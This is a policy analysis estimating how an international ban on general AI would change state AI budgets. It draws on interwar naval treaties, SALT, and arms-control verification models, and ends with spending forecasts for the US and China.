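Fujimoto and Benz see a basic difference between AI, whose development companies lead, and nuclear weapons, whose development governments led. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centers and chips for AI. The Pentagon's full 2027 request and civil research together come to about $116 billion, so these four companies alone would outspend the US government by nearly 6 to 1. Without the part of the request that depends on a separate bill, the ratio is more than 20 to 1.

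These ratios are rough. The private total includes some spending on ordinary cloud computing and leaves out other AI developers. The state total includes drones, which inflate it, and the $46 billion for infrastructure, which would pay for several years of work. For general models alone, the private share is probably much larger than the ratios suggest.

A ban could cut national AI investment by hundreds of billions of dollars but save the Treasury very little. Scrapping a battleship removed a cost from the naval budget, but if an AI company canceled a training run, the savings would go to its shareholders and lenders. The government would save only what it would have spent on its own general models and on access to new commercial ones.

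Governments can buy access to commercial models cheaply because developers spread their costs over many customers and may charge below cost while competing for market share. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered civilian agencies a year's use of their models for $1.

Replacing a rented general model with narrow systems could cost much more than renting it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that several superhuman narrow systems might together bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI. But a system that analyzes sonar or satellite images for one military has few other buyers, so the government would have to pay most of its development cost. Suppose an agency rents a general model for $10 million a year and uses it for 20 kinds of work. If a narrow replacement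 for each costs $5 million a year, the agency would need $100 million a year.

Under the draft treaty, this cost would build up slowly. Agencies could keep using the general models that existed when the treaty took effect, and would need replacements only as those models stopped meeting the agencies' needs. A stricter ban that withdrew existing models would impose the whole cost at once.

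## What do past agreements predict for total state AI spending under a ban?

Past agreements had offset ratios from about 0 to well above 1, so we cannot tell from them alone whether a ban on general AI would lower total state AI spending. They become more useful once we estimate how much state spending the ban would prevent.

Suppose a government would spend 100 on AI without a treaty, and a ban prevents 40 of it. With an offset ratio of r, the government then spends

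$$T = 100 - 40(1 - r)$$

Japan's ratio was close to 0 for most of the 1920s, after it had paid to scrap and rebuild ships. With a ratio of 0, a ban would cut total state AI spending to 60. Britain's ratio after the Washington treaty was probably no higher than 0.6 to 0.8, and a ratio of 0.75 would give a total of 90. The ratio for the 1972 SALT agreements was between about 0.6 and well above 1. With a ratio of 1.1, the total would be 104, so the ban would raise spending.

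These totals are only illustrations. The 40 is a round number, and the ratios come from warships and missiles, which differ from AI in ways that affect budgets.

### The share a ban would prevent

The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and autonomy, plus civil AI research, comes to about $116 billion. The $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and the $2.2 billion for AI research could conceivably serve general AI. Together they make up 42 percent of the total, so 40 percent is close to the highest share the American figures support.

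The true share is lower because the same computers can run narrow systems and existing general models, which would stay legal under the most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, reports a request of $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them, which is probably part of the $46 billion. The Pentagon has not said how much of the supercomputer money is for training. The table assumes that half of it would pay for training that the treaty bans, and that the treaty would also stop half of the AI research.

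| What counts as state AI spending | Total (billions of dollars) | Prevented by the ban | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request and civil research, if the ban stopped all infrastructure and AI research | 116 | 48 | 42% |
| Full request and civil research | 116 | 16 | 14% |
| The same, leaving out drones except for the software that coordinates them | 66 | 16 | 24% |
| Regular budget and civil research only | 27–30 | 1 | 4% |

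The last row matters because Congress may never approve the infrastructure money. That money is in a separate $350 billion bill. The House had offered a framework with only $60 billion for defense (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Senate did not vote on a framework before the midterm elections, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the regular budget, but according to Newsroom America they gave priority to missile defense, drones and munitions. If Congress would refuse the AI infrastructure money anyway, a ban cannot save that money. Nixon made the same point about missile defense in 1972.

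A share of 10 percent is a reasonable working figure, with a range from about 4 to 25. The formula then gives much smaller effects:

| Offset ratio | Total if the ban prevents 40 | Total if the ban prevents 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 97.5 |
| 1.1 | 104 | 101 |

The American military budget is also changing too fast for a before-and-after comparison to detect effects this small. The Pentagon's total 2027 request is 44 percent above the amount Congress enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A treaty signed during such a rise could reduce AI spending to 10 percent below what it would otherwise have been while the AI budget still grew.

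Past treaties limited weapons that governments paid for themselves, whereas an AI ban would save money mostly for companies and governments would pay to enforce it. Suppose inspections and preparations for a restart cost a government 4 a year, however much it had been spending on general AI. Those costs alone give an offset ratio of 0.1 if the ban prevents 40 of government spending a year, 0.4 if it prevents 10, and 1 if it prevents 4. The ratio for AI could therefore be higher than for any naval treaty, even if governments moved no money to other weapons.

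### Spending that a ban would cause

Governments would be most likely to move money to narrow AI where it can do the work of general AI. In the contest model, the closest substitute for a banned weapon attracts the most money. A narrow system can do well at recognizing a submarine in sonar data or a tank in a satellite image. Planning a campaign, writing software and summarizing mixed intelligence reports need broader abilities, so a ban would move less money in those fields unless several narrow systems together could do the job.

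No treaty seems likely to limit military narrow AI soon. At a summit in Spain in early 2026, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for $50 billion to build autonomous and robotic systems on a large scale. That money belongs in the no-treaty baseline, because the Pentagon wants it with or without a ban. But offices and factories would then be ready to absorb money saved on general AI. In the 1920s, by contrast, Congress was slow to fund the American navy's cruisers.

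Governments would also have to pay to replace tools they now rent cheaply. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies, together worth up to $800 million. Suppose agencies were spending that much a year, and after some years half of the rented models had become too outdated to use. If narrow replacements cost ten times as much, the government would save $400 million in rent and spend $4 billion on replacements. The net cost would be $3.6 billion, or about 3% of total state AI spending. The factor of ten is only an assumption.

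Checking compliance would be unusually expensive compared with the little a government would save. Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of monitoring out of their model of arms control because it is usually negligible beside the cost of arming and war. That assumption is reasonable for missiles, but under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to approve many small training runs, some costing less than $20,000. If American companies, universities and agencies wanted 10,000 such runs a year and each review cost $100,000, the reviews would cost $1 billion a year.

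Compensation could cost more than the reviews. If the government seized or idled chips and had to pay the owners 2 percent of the $650 billion that the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026, the bill would be $13 billion. A ban that cut a $116 billion annual budget by 10 percent would save less than that, $11.6 billion a year. To limit such losses, the draft treaty would let owners keep using their chips at monitored sites.

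Better algorithms could also make inspections more expensive. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. If progress continued at that rate, inspectors would have to lower this limit to about five chips after one year and two chips after two years to keep the same protection. After three years, even a single chip would be too many. The draft restricts research on training methods largely to prevent this. To enforce that restriction, governments would have to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the research, through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work.

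Preparing for a restart would be cheaper, because the draft lets governments keep their chips and trained models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves other countries little time to react if one government breaks out of the agreement. If governments scrapped their chips and chip factories, a restart might take a decade or more. But even the chips they keep will wear out and become obsolete, so a state that wants to be ready must keep buying new ones. If the Pentagon kept a fifth of its $29.5 billion in supercomputers mainly for a restart and replaced them every five years, staying ready would cost about $1.2 billion a year.

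How an agreement ends would also affect hedge spending. Finke warns that if developers expect an agreement to expire on a fixed date, they could use the wait to prepare a larger effort. The ban would then delay some spending without preventing it. Under an open-ended agreement with a short notice period, a state that could be left behind within four months will want to keep its data centers and staff ready all the time.

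Some of the extra spending would come before anyone signed. Because the draft lets countries keep their existing models but not improve them much, each government would want the best possible model when the limits begin. Governments have prepared similarly for past limits. Japan kept starting new capital ships in 1921 as the naval conference approached, and the Soviet Union moved tanks east of the Urals before it signed the CFE treaty.

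A government might also fund a general model as a bargaining chip. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a state program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The commission wanted to win a race, but a government could later defend such a program as leverage, as the Nixon administration did with Safeguard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wanted the United States to build a lead and then use it to negotiate an international safety regime. They doubt that China would wait for this, or that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe.

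State programs begun as leverage would be expensive compared with the savings from a ban. At the working share of 10 percent, a program costing $10 billion a year for three years would use up two and a half years of savings, even if the government then ended the program and spent none of the savings on anything else.

### Spending that a ban would discourage

A ban could reduce demand for drones and targeting software built on general models, since some of these narrow systems would lose value if the general models stopped improving. The loss would be small at first, because the old models would keep working. It would grow in fields where opponents adapt quickly, such as cyberwarfare, where a model several years old may miss new methods of attack.

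A ban might also reduce governments' fear that a rival will suddenly gain a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" and warns, for example, that AI could reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. If governments believed a ban had removed this threat, they might spend less on computing infrastructure and on narrow AI meant to keep up with it. Richardson's model predicts this kind of saving when both sides feel safer.

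How much a ban would cut spending depends on how much of today's spending comes from fear of a rival. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they cite research that attributes most of the race narrative to American sources. If they are right, a ban would prevent little Chinese spending on superintelligence, because little is under way. American officials who believe in the race could still become less afraid if inspections convinced them that China was not building superintelligence. Fear of a rival's drones would remain, since a ban on general AI would not limit them.

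Tight budgets would limit total military spending but might not limit AI spending. If the Pentagon made the trade Freedberg describes, replacing costly traditional weapons with cheap autonomous ones, state AI spending would rise even though defense spending did not. Civil agencies have less room to do this, because few have large equipment budgets to draw on.

Limits on chips could also stop some narrow AI work. Under the draft treaty, a military might cancel containers of chips meant for units in the field, or decide not to train larger narrow models to keep foreign inspectors from seeing its data. This effect depends more directly on the treaty's text than the other forces holding spending down. A ban with the much higher limit on computation that Aguirre proposes would leave nearly all narrow military work unaffected.

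### Can rivals check a ban on software?

The naval treaties limited objects that spies could count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A trained model has no crew or hull and costs almost nothing to copy, so a ban on new training would save little on the models a government already uses. A state could also steal a model that it was not allowed to train. The closest interwar parallel is probably military aircraft. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German air power, but the great powers never agreed to limit their own air forces, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers.

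Coe and Vaynman offer a more exact way to judge which limits are workable. In their model, one state can secretly try to build a weapon, and its rival can respond by arming or attacking. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a state will keep to a deal without inspections only if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the deal's value in sparing both sides an arms race or war. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

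Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 20 and G is 60. The temptation to cheat, λG − k, is then 5, and the rival needs at least a 17 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. If the weapon is decisive enough to raise G to 150, the required chance rises to 67 percent. But a decisive weapon also makes an arms race more dangerous, which makes the deal worth more. If that raises S to 50, the required chance is only 20 percent.

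If spies and satellites cannot detect cheating reliably enough, a state has to let inspectors in without revealing so much that it endangers itself. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s because the visits could have helped the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Narrower inspections can solve this problem, as they did in the INF talks. Both sides feared "anytime anywhere" visits, but they accepted inspectors at one missile factory each and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others.

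Katzke and Futerman apply this argument to AI in *The Manhattan Trap*. They add two tests from a related paper by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: whether inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. They conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses look alike and both are spreading. They think control of superintelligence projects is feasible, because such projects would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. They suggest separate agreements for narrow military systems such as drones.

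They also think verification that is far from perfect could be enough, because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that both sides would gain a great deal by avoiding it. This makes S large in the inequality. The argument depends on governments seeing the same danger. For a leader who expects to win the race and control superintelligence, G is large and S seems small, so the same monitoring would not be enough.

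The size of the projects matters just as much. Katzke and Futerman say that new ways of training AI across many locations, or more efficient algorithms, could make superintelligence projects harder to control. The draft treaty sets its limits far below the scale of a giant data center because its drafters expect such progress. Inspections would therefore have to cover ordinary AI work, where Katzke and Futerman think arms control will probably fail.

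A ban on only giant AI projects would be easier to check than one with low limits, but it would prevent little state spending because few governments pay for projects that large. A ban with low limits would prevent more spending, but it would cost more to enforce and might fail. A large net saving is therefore unlikely in either case.

Protecting military secrets from inspectors can also raise spending. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. The Department of War says its infrastructure plan combines shared and regional computing centers that would support both a training core and military operations. To let inspectors see the training clusters but not the military systems, the government might have to build separate facilities, which cost more than shared ones.

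Governments could also avoid inspecting military sites by restricting civilian AI, so that any large training run would be suspicious. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, a ban on making any mechanized vehicles, civilian or military. Spies could have detected violations more easily, but the cost to the economy would have been huge. The draft AI treaty takes this approach too, though it allows companies to use existing models. Most of the cost would fall on companies and their customers, so it would not appear in a state's AI budget.

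### Who expects savings and who expects displacement?

There seems to be no published estimate of how a general-AI ban would change government budgets. Existing claims are mostly about where money and effort would go.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence may draw resources away from safer uses such as medical research and consumer products, so an agreement would leave more for them. They cite Coe and Vaynman's calculation that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, enough to pay for large programs against poverty and disease. But few of the resources Katzke and Futerman have in mind are government money, so a ban could shift them to safer uses without lowering any state's AI spending.

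Rendall and colleagues suggest that steering AI development may be more feasible than limiting what AI can do, and they report proposals to favor systems that help defenders. A government that followed this advice would deliberately redirect some of its spending. Because they regard a race as a threat to human survival, they would count this as a success even if it saved no money.

Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a way to lower the risk of human extinction, not to save money. They accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean losing some useful AI. They also want to encourage narrow applications such as self-driving cars, which suggests that they expect some reallocation.

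A ban might save little if governments spend little on AI. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI was only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks the United States and China are competing over how well their militaries adopt AI, and that spending matters less. The 2027 request would raise AI's share to about 8 percent with drones, or about 4 percent without them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the total without drones includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems. If Congress rejects the separate bill, the share would fall to between 2 and 3 percent even with drones, much closer to Scharre's figure.

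Scharre's point about adoption implies that a ban might not reduce military competition much. Armed forces still learning to use existing models could spend years and a great deal of money training people, connecting databases and changing procedures. None of this would require better models, and the draft treaty would allow all of it.

### What to expect in the first three years and later

The forecasts below are for the United States and assume an agreement like the draft treaty, under which existing models remain legal. Spending without a treaty is set at 100, so each unit is worth about $1.2 billion if that spending equals the full 2027 request. The figures are judgments based on the estimates above.

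| | First three years | Fourth to tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| General-AI spending prevented | −10 | −25 |
| Money moved to narrow AI | +5 | +12 |
| Net cost of replacing rented models | 0 | +3 |
| Inspections and compensation | +5 | +2 |
| Readiness to restart | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 101 | 94 |

The first row rises from 10 to 25 because, without a ban, governments would probably use general models for more of their work each year. By the later period, the ban would prevent purchases that are now only planned or that no one has thought of yet. The second row assumes that half of the prevented spending moves to narrow AI, a share roughly midway between Japan's in the 1920s and the upper estimates for Britain. Compensation of $13 billion, spread over the first three years, makes up about 4 of the 5 units for inspections and compensation.

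In the first three years, total American state AI spending would probably stay within about 5 percent of the baseline or rise above it (about 70 percent confidence). The agreement would add costs immediately, while most of the purchases it prevented would have come later. Spending would be about 97 percent of the baseline if the government paid no compensation, and more than 101 percent if it had to pay for a large share of the idle chips. Any rush to train models before signing, or any program begun as a bargaining chip, would also add costs, but these would appear in earlier budgets.

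A suitable baseline would be the last multi-year Pentagon plan made before talks began, lowered to match what Congress had been approving. The forecast would be wrong if inflation-adjusted total AI spending in the third year was more than 5 percent below that baseline while the rest of the defense budget was still on plan. If both had fallen, the cause would more likely be a general cut or a more peaceful world.

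From the fourth to the tenth year, total spending would probably be below the no-treaty baseline, most likely by 5 to 10 percent. Confidence in this forecast is only about 55 percent, because it depends on how much general AI governments would otherwise have bought. AI budgets would very likely still be larger than on the day of signing, since spending on drones and other narrow systems would keep growing, so the public might not notice the saving.

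China's government is more likely to save money than the US government, because it pays for far more data centers. Bank of America's upper figure for Chinese state AI spending in 2025 was $56 billion. If a quarter of that paid for capacity to train large general models, which is a guess, a ban could prevent $14 billion a year in spending. But China publishes no AI budget, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the money had moved to narrow systems.

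The best test of the later forecast would come when governments relaxed the limits. Finke expects them to raise the cap on computation in stages, so researchers could test it several times. If the ban had been saving money, total spending should rise after an increase in the cap, because spending on general AI would grow by more than spending on narrow AI, inspections and restart capacity fell. The forecast would be wrong if those cuts fully offset the growth and left the total unchanged.
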